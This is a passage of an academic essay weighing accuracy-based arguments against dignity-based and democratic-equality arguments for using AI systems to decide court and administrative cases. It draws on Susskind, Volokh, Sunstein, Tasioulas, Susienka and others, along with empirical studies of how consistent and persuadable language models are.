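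Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, gives a more general reason to judge decisions by their results rather than by who makes them. In *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* (2018), he argues that people want the results that professionals deliver, not the professionals, an idea he calls outcome-thinking. Patients want health, and litigants want their disputes resolved "fairly and with finality". On this view, an AI system doesn't need to imitate a judge or advocate as long as it resolves the dispute. Coglianese's example of eBay fits this argument well. The company offers an automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and people who use it are more inclined to return than people who never had a dispute.

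Susskind admits three limits. Some ways of working might be valuable in themselves, though he struggles to think of examples. A new system must be able to last without the old one that supplied its knowledge. People may also want something other than what they need. He treats these limits as peripheral, but the first is the main point in dispute. A cancer patient can describe a cure without mentioning a doctor, but it is much less obvious that a litigant can describe a fair resolution without mentioning how someone reached it. Susskind's description of what litigants want includes the word "fairly".

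In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, proposed a way to evaluate a program's results in law, where people often disagree about the right answer. The program would compete against about ten average performers in a field, and a panel of experts would grade the work without knowing who produced it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. The performers must come from the right pool, so a program being considered for the Supreme Court must match experienced appellate judges.

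Volokh would judge an AI's answers to questions of law by whether they persuade. An AI judge would write the strongest argument for each possible result and choose the most persuasive one. He reasons that if this argument convinces the experts, they have concluded that the result is correct. He would first use such programs to draft opinions for human judges, then let them decide cases once judges consistently accepted the drafts. He requires written opinions because he thinks few people would accept an AI judge that announced only who had won. He treats fact-finding separately because a persuasive account of what happened can still be false.

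### Noise

People also care whether their outcome depends on luck, which an average error rate doesn't measure. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has made this concern central to the case for algorithms. In *Noise* (2021), Sunstein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony distinguish three kinds of noise.

Level noise is variation in how severe judges are overall. One judge might release 80 percent of defendants on bail while a colleague releases 50 percent of a similar group. Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Two judges might both release 65 percent, but one is strict about drug charges and the other about theft. Occasion noise is variation within a single judge, who might detain a defendant in the afternoon but would have released the same person that morning. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* calls a judge's general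 severity a bias, which is correct for that judge considered alone, but differences in severity across the court are noise.

In the book, the total error of numerical judgments is bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose officials who rate disabilities on a 100-point scale are 3 points too high on average, and the noise in their ratings, measured as a standard deviation, is 4 points. Their total error is 9 + 16 = 25. A program with no noise and a bias of 4 points has an error of 16, so it is more accurate. If its bias is 6 points, its error is 36, and it is less accurate than the officials even though it gives identical claims the same rating.

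Sunstein writes in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, that an algorithm outperforms bail judges because it is less biased and "not at all noisy". A fixed formula is almost automatically free of noise, but someone has to show that each new tool is less biased. Sunstein accepts this, and warns in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or through the outcome they are designed to predict. Consistency can also make an error harder to escape. An applicant wrongly refused by one loan officer can try another bank, but this won't help if every bank uses the same program.

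### When machines can write opinions

Huq limited his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers, that depend on predicting something measurable, and that have plenty of past data behind them, such as decisions about welfare, hiring and bail. He thought machines could not handle decisions with an ethical element, which excluded much of what happens in court. He called writing about AI judges, including Volokh's, "fanciful speculation".

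Language models have removed much of that limit. Jeffrey Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer, reports in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) that these models can read both sides' papers, analyze the issues and draft a ruling. Briggs thinks an AI system could soon reach a decision and write the first draft of a judgment. So the claim that people are owed the more accurate decider now extends to courts, where Huq didn't expect it to apply.

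Accuracy is harder to define for legal appeals than for lending, because a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repay, but nothing that happens after an appeal reveals who should have won. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Whether the model or the judges were more accurate depends on whether mercy is part of a correct decision or sympathy only distorts judgment.

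Ehrlich thinks AI can match or exceed judges in accuracy, fidelity to law, disinterestedness, emotional discipline and productivity, but lacks conscience, by which he means the ability to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a legitimate way around it. A defender of accuracy could answer that judges who show mercy unevenly add noise, and that if mercy belongs in a legal system, it should be defined, built into the standard and tested for. But mercy would have to be defined before the cases arise, and conscience matters most in cases that nobody foresaw.

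Researchers have now run something close to Volokh's contest. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 professors wrote and answered 40 questions that students might ask about contract law. They made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons and preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75 percent of the time. They flagged 3.5 percent of AI answers as potentially harmful to students, against 12 percent of human ones. This is strong evidence that AI can meet the standards lawyers apply to each other's explanations. But the experiment did not test deciding between two opposing parties, which is the harder part of a judge's job.

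Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much a model's decision depends on the quality of the advocates. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the original judges had split, had four models argue each side, and asked 20 model configurations to decide. On average, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on which configuration decided. The best advocate beat the worst between 63 and more than 90 percent of the time.

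Volokh's design partly avoids this problem, because his AI judge writes the best argument for each side and so can compensate for a weak lawyer. But it still has to compare the two arguments, and when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in which they presented the parties, the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials. They did not test human judges, who may also favor better advocates, and the best models they used are now about a year old.

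These results also complicate Sunstein's claim about noise, which fits a fixed formula better than a language model. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked older models each of 500 hard questions 20 times, with settings meant to remove randomness. The models gave conflicting answers on 10.6 to 50.4 percent of the questions. But *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable, and the people's answers varied far more. Language models may therefore remove much of the variation between judges but keep a form of occasion noise, in which the order of the arguments can affect the decision, as a judge's mood might.

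A right to a well-calibrated decision would need new tests to cover such systems. Huq's requirement of sound training data made sense for a program that learned from one agency's records, but it is of little help in judging a model that learned from a vast amount of general text. An auditor would have to test the model by repeating cases, swapping the parties, and changing legally irrelevant facts. If the result changes, the court could send the case to a panel or a human judge, because the model does not consistently favor the same side.

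### The person whom the better system gets wrong

Suppose officials would wrongly refuse housing aid to 5,000 out of 100,000 eligible applicants, and a machine would wrongly refuse 1,000. On Huq's account, the machine is the better choice. But an official would probably have approved some of those 1,000 people, and they still go without aid they qualify for, even though the machine is accurate on average.

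One answer is that, before anyone knew who would lose, everyone had a better chance of a correct decision with the machine. This is a reasonable justification if it is true of each person, but average accuracy cannot show that it is. A program that matched names and birth dates could be very accurate across all applicants and still be likely to be wrong about Catherine Taylor, who shared both with a convicted woman. She could fairly ask how well it worked for people in her position.

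*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) develops a claim of this kind. It proposes that anyone who applies a data-driven rule should consider how individualized the rule is, how uncertain its result is for the particular person, and how much harm a mistake would do. The proposal does not require a human to make the decision. A program could flag a match as unreliable because the name is common, and require more identification before refusing anyone.

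Even a well-designed program will make mistakes about some people, and their claim to a correct decision does not depend on its error rate. If a law grants aid to eligible families, an eligible family is entitled to that aid no matter how good the procedure that refused it. Once the family can show the mistake, leaving the refusal in place only makes the system less accurate. The accuracy view therefore supports a process for correcting individual errors alongside audits, and Huq's worry about unequal appeals is a reason to design that process well. For example, when one complaint exposes a fault, the agency could reopen every file the fault affected, including those of people who never complained. This argument does not require a human reviewer if a second machine would find the mistake more reliably.

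## The view that respect for persons requires a human decider

Suppose a court's AI system sentences Daniel, who has pleaded guilty to armed robbery, to nine years in prison. Experienced judges review the file and agree that nine years is the right sentence. An appeal court would find no error, so Daniel has no complaint on the accuracy view. Susienka thinks the court may still have wronged him, because nobody took responsibility for deciding that he should lose nine years of his life.

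Susienka states the claim more strongly in an abstract on the journal's website than in the article itself. In the abstract, she writes that a machine's decision in some cases "would itself be an injustice", even if human experts think it correct. In the article, she writes that such decisions risk degrading human dignity, and she accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. This weaker claim is consistent with a pro tanto right, which other considerations can outweigh.

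### How a correct decision could wrong someone

The argument begins with a distinction the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, so people deserve it to different degrees. Recognition respect is due to everyone simply as a person. Showing it means treating the fact that someone is a person as limiting what you may do to them. A judge may think very little of Daniel, who pointed a gun at a shopkeeper, but she owes him the same recognition respect she owes the shopkeeper.

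Susienka's next premise is that in high-stakes decisions, recognition respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight". She means that a moral agent, someone who can act for moral reasons and take responsibility for doing so, must endorse the decision as right for this particular person, knowing how it will affect his life. In Daniel's case, someone would have to understand that his young daughter will be nearly grown when he gets out, and still conclude that he should serve the nine years.

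She then argues that an AI system cannot do this. It can pursue goals and respond to its surroundings, but in her view it has no self-consciousness or emotions and cannot take on a responsibility. Having a clerk read the system's output aloud does not solve the problem, because the clerk only reports the decision. If she is right, nobody has shown Daniel recognition respect, even though his sentence is correct.

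The premise about moral weight is the most open to doubt. Darwall's recognition respect requires people to take account of the fact that someone is a person, but they can often do that in advance and for everyone at once. Legislators who abolish flogging show this respect for future prisoners they will never meet. The designers of a sentencing system could likewise rule out sentences that nobody should have to serve. Susienka needs a reason why a court owes Daniel more than this, and she looks for it in human vulnerability and in the duties that come with certain roles.

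### Vulnerability and the duties of a role

A judge can fall ill, lose a child or go to prison, so she has some idea of what her decision does to a person. Susienka thinks this shared vulnerability can give rise to compassion and helps a judge see a defendant as an equal who happens to be in her power. Susienka considers the objection that a court would treat people as equals if it sent all of them before the same unbiased AI. She answers that they would receive the same treatment without anyone having recognized them as equals.

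Shared vulnerability does not guarantee compassion. A judge who was once robbed at gunpoint may be harsher on Daniel because of it. Susienka needs only the weaker claim that vulnerability makes recognition possible, but even if that is true, Daniel has no assurance that his judge will recognize him.

Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics, such as the record of others in the same zip code, when each person deserves a judgment about their own case. This objection is less convincing. She writes that probabilities give us no information about an individual case, but a patient who learns that an operation kills one person in three has learned something important. Human judges and doctors also generalize from people they have seen before. The objection applies more to a risk score with a few dozen inputs than to a language model. The model can read Daniel's whole file,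 including the letters from his family, so if its decision still lacks something, it isn't information about him.

Susienka's better reason comes from the roles people hold. Much of the writing on AI and responsibility concerns "responsibility gaps", where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Susienka is interested in cases where a responsible person already exists. A judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in her courtroom, and a doctor owes care to his own patients. If they hand the decision to a machine, they fail to do something they owe to a particular individual. So on Susienka's account, the designers' general respect for defendants is not enough, because the designers have no relationship with Daniel.

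Ordinary cases partly support Susienka's view that people deserve a human who both makes the decision and communicates it. A surgeon who tells a family by automated message that the patient has died has failed them, even though the message is accurate. But the surgeon's failure lies in how he told them, and there was no decision left to make. The example therefore supports the demand for human communication much more clearly than the demand for a human decision. A court could meet the demand for human communication by having a judge explain the machine's sentence to Daniel in person.

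The argument from roles also covers fewer cases than the laws do. Elena's bank owed her honesty and fair treatment, but a loan officer hardly has a doctor's duty of care toward someone who applies through a website. And roles can change. If a legislature moved sentencing from judges to a machine, judges would no longer have the duty Susienka accuses them of neglecting. She could reply that citizens have responsibilities to one another, so the legislature would be wrong to end the relationship between judge and defendant. The argument would then rest on what citizens owe each other, which is far less definite than what a judge owes a defendant.

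### What deciders lose

Susienka's second argument is about the people who hand decisions over. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that a democracy weakens when its members lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Making hard decisions helps people keep that sense, and she thinks a life in which they exercise this ability is part of human dignity.

Her legal example comes from the law professor Norman Spaulding, who wrote that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who must sentence Daniel to nine years may come to think that the law punishes robbery too severely. Jurors have sometimes refused to convict under laws they thought unjust. If a system applied the law correctly thousands of times a year, fewer people would be in a position to react this way.

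Brownsword raises a similar worry in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*. He argues that people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, and that a culture of relying on smart machines might damage the conditions in which they learn to do so. He recommends that international agencies monitor the effect and take precautions. Neither he nor Susienka measures the loss, and it probably depends on how many decisions people hand over, since a judge who uses AI only for parking disputes still gets plenty of practice at judging.

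Even if the loss is real, it is odd for Daniel to rely on it. He has no duty to give judges practice in moral judgment, least of all if that practice makes a mistaken sentence more likely. The argument gives a society a reason to have humans make some decisions, but it does not give the person judged a claim of his own. Susienka's concessions show the difference, since she would not prevent people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because human judges in their country had a history of bias against people like them. A defendant can waive something owed to him, but his consent does not preserve the judge's capacities.

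In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) think that most worries about AI and dignity are about social standing. In their view, every human being has intrinsic dignity, which no technology can reduce. Judges also have a social dignity that comes from their office, and they keep it partly by reasoning well and explaining themselves. If judges come to oversee the outputs of a system they do not understand, they may lose that social dignity, and courts may lose public trust with it.

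This challenges Susienka less than it first appears to. Tamez and Symons accept that people can fail to honor intrinsic dignity even though they cannot diminish it, and they suggest that leaving older people to the care of robots may be an example. Susienka says much the same about AI judges. The disagreement matters more for her second argument. If part of what deciders lose is status, the loss might be worth accepting in return for fairer sentences, and Tamez and Symons allow that it can be a good thing for some roles to lose dignity. Their main objection to that trade is that algorithmic tools do not yet bring enough benefit to justify it, but this objection gets weaker as the tools improve.

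### Answering for one decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas defends human judges without appealing to their emotion or compassion. He deliberately argues from the rule of law, a value one would expect machines to serve well. He understands it narrowly, as a set of formal requirements, such as that laws be public, clear and stable and that officials decide cases as the law says. A consistent machine might meet that last requirement better than tired or prejudiced judges.

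According to Tasioulas, the requirement matters because it respects people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their own judgment. People can take the law into account in their plans only if officials apply it. He argues that full respect for this capacity requires a decider who has it too. He thinks a machine falls short in explaining its decisions, in answering for them, and in having a common standing with the people it judges.

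He describes a human judge as making three commitments. She accepts the law as a standard worth following, undertakes to decide cases as it requires, and holds that it requires a nine-year sentence for Daniel. She could have refused any of these, so the sentence is hers, and Daniel can challenge her for it. An AI system cannot consider whether to commit itself to the legal system at all, so on this view it has never taken a position that it could answer for.

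Volokh anticipated this argument and rejected it. He regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to sound and fair results, so if an AI judge gives better results at lower cost, people have what they wanted. Tasioulas replies that people value an answerable judge even when they think she got the case wrong. Litigants with poor chances still want their day in court, which is some evidence for Tasioulas's view, though they may mainly want someone to listen rather than a judge who answers for the outcome.

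Another of his examples proves less. He notes that people have reason to choose their own life partner even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. This shows that how someone reaches a decision can matter apart from the result. But a person choosing a partner is making a decision about her own life, while Daniel does not choose his sentence under either system.

An obvious objection is that humans always answer for an automated court, since people chose the training data and tested the system, and a minister decided to adopt it. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point" but replies that answering for a system differs from answering for one decision. A judge who sentences Daniel to nine years has to say why he should serve that long. If Daniel asks the minister instead, the minister can truthfully say that the system makes fewer mistakes than judges did. That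 is a good answer to give voters, but every other prisoner would get the same one, and the minister may never have imagined a case like Daniel's.

The distinction is sound, but human courts do not always provide the more personal kind of answer. A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and a convicted defendant usually cannot question the jurors. If a jury can still treat him with respect, then respect does not require a decider who answers to him directly. Tasioulas could say that jurors commit themselves to their verdict even if no one can make them explain it. In that case, the commitment is what matters, and openness to challenge is something good courts add.

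### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas also values reciprocity, his term for officials and citizens recognizing one another as rational agents and acting accordingly. Citizens guide their conduct by the law, and officials commit to judging that conduct by the same law. This relationship is visible in a trial, where the parties argue about what the law required of them and the judge has to respond. He thinks reciprocity exists both between human beings in general and between members of the same political community. Juries extend it by letting citizens without legal training judge.

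Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, have learned by trial and error. They hurry from patient to patient, prescribing like tyrants without listening or explaining. Free doctors treat free people. They study the causes of disease, work with patients and their friends, teach patients what they can, and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should open with a preamble that persuades citizens of the laws' purpose. Tasioulas sees the free doctor as a model for judges, and he thinks the slave doctor's way of learning resembles that of a machine-learning system trained on past data.

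But Plato was contrasting two ways of using authority, and the slave doctor is human, as are the many officials who use authority as he does. The comparison with machines is also weaker than it was in 2021, when Tasioulas gave the lecture on which the chapter is based. A language model can now ask a patient questions, explain a diagnosis in plain words and adjust to the answers, which looks much more like the free doctor. Tasioulas would now have to say that the partnership is missing because the machine has not committed itself to the patient's health or to anything else.

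*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) supports Daniel's view. It holds that respect between people depends on each recognizing the other's authority to make moral demands. Current chatbots imitate that relationship but lack the capacities for it, and the paper concludes that users act against their own dignity when they treat a chatbot as a moral agent. The paper discusses chatbots in general, but the problem would be worse in court, because Daniel could not leave the conversation as a chatbot user can. He would have to plead for leniency to a system that could not recognize his right to ask.

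Tasioulas expects the complaint that he compares real machines with ideal judges, since real judges also reason in ways nobody can see and sometimes invent their justifications afterward. He replies that human courts are at least capable of living up to these ideals, so people can reasonably hope that they will. That is a reason to reform human courts, but it would not be much comfort to a defendant whose judge ignored his arguments.

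He also concedes that reciprocity can lose some or all of its value if decisions systematically depart from the law. So errors can reduce the value of reciprocity as well as weigh against it. Someone who planned her life around the law gains little from a shared commitment to it if judges regularly get the law wrong. Human courts may keep most of the value he describes if their judges err only slightly more often than a machine, but little of it may remain if they err far more often.

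### Hurried and hostile officials

Huq argues against a right to a human decision, but Susienka lists him among its advocates and does not respond to his objections. His first objection is that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything. He cites a 2011 survey that found U.S. Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses, including the status of an institution, equality, liberty and personal integrity. He thinks the word is useful only as part of a fuller moral theory.

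Susienka partly meets this demand, since recognition respect and moral weight are definite enough to test against cases. But she also says that a broad conception of dignity is better at this stage of the debate, and she moves between respect for the person judged, the flourishing of deciders and the health of democracy, which can conflict. For example, an overworked judge might exercise her moral capacities most fully by struggling alone with a difficult case, while the defendant would be better off if the judge used a reliable tool.

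Huq's next objection is harder to answer. He doubts that people get more respect from a human than from a machine, especially where officials process cases in bulk. An official may spend a few minutes going through your failings aloud, in public, before ranking you. She may also dislike you or people like you. A machine feels no contempt for anyone, and many people might prefer to have it examine their debts or criminal record.

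Susienka can reply that a human decider is necessary but not sufficient for recognition respect. A contemptuous judge fails to show it, as does a machine. This reply keeps her theory consistent, but it makes a bare right to a human decision much less valuable. An official who decides 70 benefit claims in a seven-hour day has six minutes for each. If the official never takes in what a refusal would mean for the family in the file, she does not bear the moral weight as Susienka defines it. Neither she nor a machine then shows the family recognition respect, so the family might as well have the more accurate decider.

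A defender of human decisions could demand more officials with more time. That would answer Huq's objection, but a government could probably afford it for only a small share of its decisions. Prison sentences and the removal of children from their parents would be natural candidates. Susienka suggests that the right should cover decisions about liberty, health and relationships, and that public debate should settle the details. Huq's objection gives her a practical reason to keep the list short.

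### Custom, participation and mercy

Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decider is a product of its time. Treatment that people now find dehumanizing may seem sensible and ordinary to their children. Similar changes have happened before. For example, few people today feel slighted when a cash machine, rather than a bank teller, refuses them.

Getting used to something does not make it respectful. Many societies have taught some of their members to expect inferior treatment, and Susienka fears this kind of adjustment, in which relying on machines gradually changes how people see one another. But custom affects what an action expresses. If a country sent everyone, including its ministers, before AI judges and regarded this as the careful way to decide, sending Daniel before one would not imply that he mattered less. Susienka relies partly on the attitudes that a decision communicates,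 and that part of her case could weaken as customs change. Her claim that someone should take responsibility for what happens to Daniel does not depend on custom.

A related argument concerns participation in decisions. Huq finds that the American rights to a lawyer and to self-representation mainly protect a defendant's choice of representative rather than participation itself, because most defendants speak through lawyers and courts tightly restrict those who don't. He concludes that existing law gives little support to a right to take part in person for its own sake.

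In a footnote, however, Huq admits that he may not have a complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan. In a 1998 article, Allan argued that the law's moral claim to people's allegiance depends on letting them take part as morally responsible equals. Huq says that examples from current law cannot refute a claim about what makes a state legitimate, and he has no full theory of legitimacy of his own. He says only that he is not persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations.

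States bind people by statute without consulting each of them, which counts against the broadest reading of Allan's claim. The claim is more plausible when the state singles out one person to condemn. A court that imprisoned Daniel without hearing him would be treating him as a problem to manage. But this shows only that Daniel must have a chance to speak. To conclude that a human must listen, Allan would need something like Tasioulas's idea of reciprocity, that a person cannot really take part in deliberation with a thing that does not deliberate as a fellow citizen.

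Some people want a human to decide their case because they hope for mercy. Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy, so it is a poor basis for a right to a human decision. Tasioulas partly answers this by pointing out that legal rules sometimes include mercy, as when sentencing guidelines reduce the punishment of offenders who repent. He adds that reason itself may require a judge to depart from a rule that would cause an injustice nobody foresaw. An offender may therefore have a claim to leniency in some cases. But if the reasons for leniency are good, a sufficiently capable machine might identify them too.

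### The judge who adopts a machine's answer

Courts are more likely to combine judges with machines than to choose between them. Justice Kristina Stern, an Australian judge, describes a Chinese platform called Phoenix in her *Commentary On John Tasioulas*, given at the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025). Phoenix can prepare a draft judgment for a judge to review and sign. According to an April 2025 report, courts had used it in more than 15,000 cases and become nearly 40 percent more efficient.

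Susienka doubts that a signature is enough, because people who can overrule a machine feel pressure to agree with it, and efficient institutions have little reason to encourage them to disagree. She quotes a 2019 Council of Europe study in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warned that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for systems they only partly control. So someone can take the blame for Daniel's sentence without having considered whether he deserved it.

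Luke Walton makes a similar point in a self-published paper, *the decision no one authored*. Walton argues that a person may be free to override a system and remain answerable for the outcome, yet never examine the values that framed the decision. For example, a judge might check that a draft judgment applies the guidelines correctly but not notice that the draft treats the risk of reoffending as the only thing that matters.

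A person can rely on a machine and still make the decision. A doctor may trust a program's reading of a scan, then discuss the result with her patient and recommend an operation. She takes a fact from the program but decides for herself what to do. Susienka objects to people who report an AI's conclusion "without taking it up and endorsing it", which implies that someone who does endorse it can take moral responsibility for it.

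Sentencing makes this harder, because the machine's answer is the whole decision. Suppose a judge reads Daniel's file, hears from him and settles on nine years before she looks at the system's draft, which also proposes nine. She can endorse the sentence as her own, and Daniel gets both the accurate decision and a judge who answers for it. But suppose she had settled on seven, and knows that the system makes fewer mistakes than she does. If she switches to nine, she can honestly tell Daniel only that she trusts the system more than herself. That is close to the minister's answer, and it does not explain why he should serve the two extra years. If she keeps to seven, she takes responsibility for a sentence that is probably wrong.

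A human endorser can therefore satisfy both views only when the judge and the machine agree. When they disagree, the judge might study the draft's reasoning and be persuaded by it, and she could then adopt the nine-year sentence sincerely. If she isn't persuaded, the court has to choose between a sentence that a person sincerely endorses and the one more likely to be correct.

### If an AI became a moral agent

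Susienka and Tasioulas both rely on claims about what AI lacks, and those claims could be false of future systems. Progress so far doesn't settle whether they will be, because a system can become more accurate and work longer without supervision and still be unable to take responsibility. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) draws this distinction between agency in engineering and agency in law and philosophy, which also requires a capacity for moral responsibility.

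A society's declaring an AI to be a person would not be enough either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that communities confer, and dignity as the recognition respect due to anyone who has that status. On this view, people might come to owe an AI recognition respect. But the AI could deserve that respect without being able to show it to others, just as infants deserve recognition respect but could not bear the responsibility of sentencing Daniel.

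If an AI could weigh moral reasons and commit itself to a decision, most of Tasioulas's case against it would fail, because he objects to its lack of rational autonomy. He could still say that such a judge did not belong to Daniel's political community. Susienka could reply similarly, since she doubts that people should pass their moral responsibilities to an agent that lacks the obligations people have to one another.

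That reply is weaker for judges and doctors than it may seem, because obligations can come with a job. A doctor who covers for a colleague has duties to the colleague's patients even if she has never met them. An artificial moral agent might acquire duties to defendants in the same way. It could less easily share their vulnerability, since a system that its operators can copy and restore does not face prison or death as Daniel does. Susienka's worry about deciders would also remain, because citizens who left all their judging to a wise machine would lose the practice of judging.

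It would also be hard to know when this had happened. A language model can already write that it regrets having to impose a sentence, and Susienka warns that people who grow attached to chatbots may believe such things too easily. Daniel can't see into a human judge's mind either, but he knows that she is human, as he is, and that humans are capable of caring what happens to him. He would have no such reason to trust an AI judge, so a court that wanted to appoint one would need evidence about how it worked, beyond what it said in court.

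## The view that democratic equality requires human judges

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, ask why humans should still make legal decisions if machines come to make them better. The two American law professors expected the usual defense of human judges, that they catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improved. They wanted a reason for keeping human judges that would still hold then, and found it in the idea that citizens of a democracy govern themselves.

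### Judging and being judged

This view rests on role-reversibility, the condition that the judge and the person judged could have been in each other's place. The judge who sentences Daniel for armed robbery lives under the same law as he does, so another judge could send her to prison if she robbed a shop. A machine that sentenced him would not meet this condition, because it could never be sent to prison itself.

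Aristotle described democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, explain that the usual argument for this arrangement is that people who have to live under their own decisions are less likely to make harsh ones. This argument is instrumental, so it would no longer apply if a machine reliably gave fair sentences. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim that role-reversibility has value even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

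Suppose a queen applies the same rule as a democratic court and gives Daniel the same nine-year sentence. The sentence is just as deserved, but the queen is not bound by the law she applies. A judge in a democracy can tell Daniel that citizens have imposed this law on themselves, and that it happens to fall on him rather than on her. Daniel can reply that he might have been the one judging. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that applying the law counts as self-rule only if the person who applies it must also obey it. Their argument rests entirely on this relationship between citizens, whereas Susienka mentions citizens' responsibility to one another as one consideration among several.

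But the comparison changes several things at once. People may object to the queen because nobody elected her and nobody can remove her or repeal her laws. None of those reasons applies to an AI court that a parliament created and can abolish. A better test would be an elected judge whom the law exempts from prosecution for life. Many people would object to her too, which supports Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. But they might object because they expect an exempt judge to be careless with other people's liberty, a worry they would not have about a machine with a proven record.

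### The jury and the limits of the claim

The criminal jury comes closest to the ideal. Jurors come from the general population, decide only one case, and could one day be defendants themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that jurors respond "as humans, not as officials", in a passage quoted by the law professor Frank Pasquale in a 2019 review for Jotwell. The two writers think a jury trial acknowledges what a conviction does to a person, even when a professional judge would have reached the same verdict. They argue that this explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that countries adopted juries for this reason.

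Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's account fits juries better than Tasioulas's does. Tasioulas values judges who answer for their decisions, but jurors give no reasons for theirs. For Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, it is enough that the people who convict Daniel are fellow citizens living under the same law.

But Daniel pleaded guilty, so no jury considered his case. A single judge sentenced him, and she may have been a judge for twenty years. Sparks and Jayaram point out that judges and administrators often stay in their positions for years and decide the cases of people much less fortunate than themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat role-reversibility as a matter of degree and accept that many existing courts do badly on it. Some fail completely. For example, an immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported from her own country, so she could never be in the position of the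 people she orders to leave. On this view, a country would lose less by replacing her with a machine than by replacing a jury.

They also accept that other considerations can outweigh role-reversibility. In a separate article about robot lawyers, Henderson argues that machines could replace defense lawyers entirely. Prosecutors are a harder case because they can drop charges and courts can rarely review that choice, but he thinks the benefits of automating prosecution might outweigh the loss, as long as the final decision stays with a human judge or jury, or at least with a decision-maker who could have been the defendant.

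That last condition leaves room for some future machines. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest, half in jest, that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants. Their test differs from Tasioulas's in that the law would have to be able to punish the AI, which would also have to be able to reason and commit itself. Pasquale doubts that punishing a robot would mean much, because a company could program one to look remorseful in jail, but it would not feel the loss of its freedom.

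### Whether equality favors the machine

The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram doubt that the mere possibility of swapping places makes a decision democratic. They imagine a society that picks some children at random to be rulers for life, with wide discretion in interpreting the law. Every citizen could have been a ruler, but it would be hard to call the rulers' decisions democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that a judge must also remain answerable to the law, and that being picked at random as a child is not enough. On this answer, most career judges' decisions would still count as democratic. It also means that judges' answerability to the law matters more than the possibility that anyone could have become a judge.

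A judge who lives under the same law as the defendant may still not see herself in him. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral…*, van Grunsven writes that people notice the humanity of some lives less readily than others, and gives the example of how non-autistic people perceive autistic people. Ehrlich has a rival ideal of judging, in which judges have no personal stake in a case and set aside their sympathies. Living under the robbery law does not give a judge a stake in Daniel's case, so the two ideals are compatible on that point. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want the judge to think "there but for the grace of god", which is close to the sympathy that Ehrlich wants her to control.

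Sparks and Jayaram go further and argue that equality gives people a reason to prefer machines. They start from the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A judge with discretion over Daniel's sentence has a little of the same power. Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable if, among other conditions, citizens can contest the decisions and have an equal say over the laws behind them. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a person whom the police search on a vague "reasonable suspicion" still depends on an officer's will. A machine has no will of its own, so a sentence it gave Daniel would not depend on mood or on whether he had shown enough deference.

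Sparks and Jayaram accept the obvious reply, that the machine does what its owners want, for a badly governed system. They would require that elected representatives, or people acting for them, adopt the system, that it weigh only factors all citizens could accept, and that people be able to contest its decisions. They think even a system that merely carried out officials' wishes would have one advantage, because the officials would have to settle the criteria in advance and could not adjust them for a defendant they disliked.

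Sparks and Jayaram still think most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even justly. Their explanation is that citizens can judge human judges back. Part of the inequality in a caste system is that the lower castes have no standing to reproach the upper ones, whereas Daniel can blame his judge and she may feel it. He can criticize a machine's decision, but it makes no sense to resent the machine, and its designers can often say they never foresaw a case like his. This version of role-reversibility fits career judges well, since a judge who will almost certainly never stand trial can still feel ashamed of a cruel sentence. They are unsure whether democracy needs citizens to be able to blame those who judge them, or whether being able to complain is enough.

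### Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply

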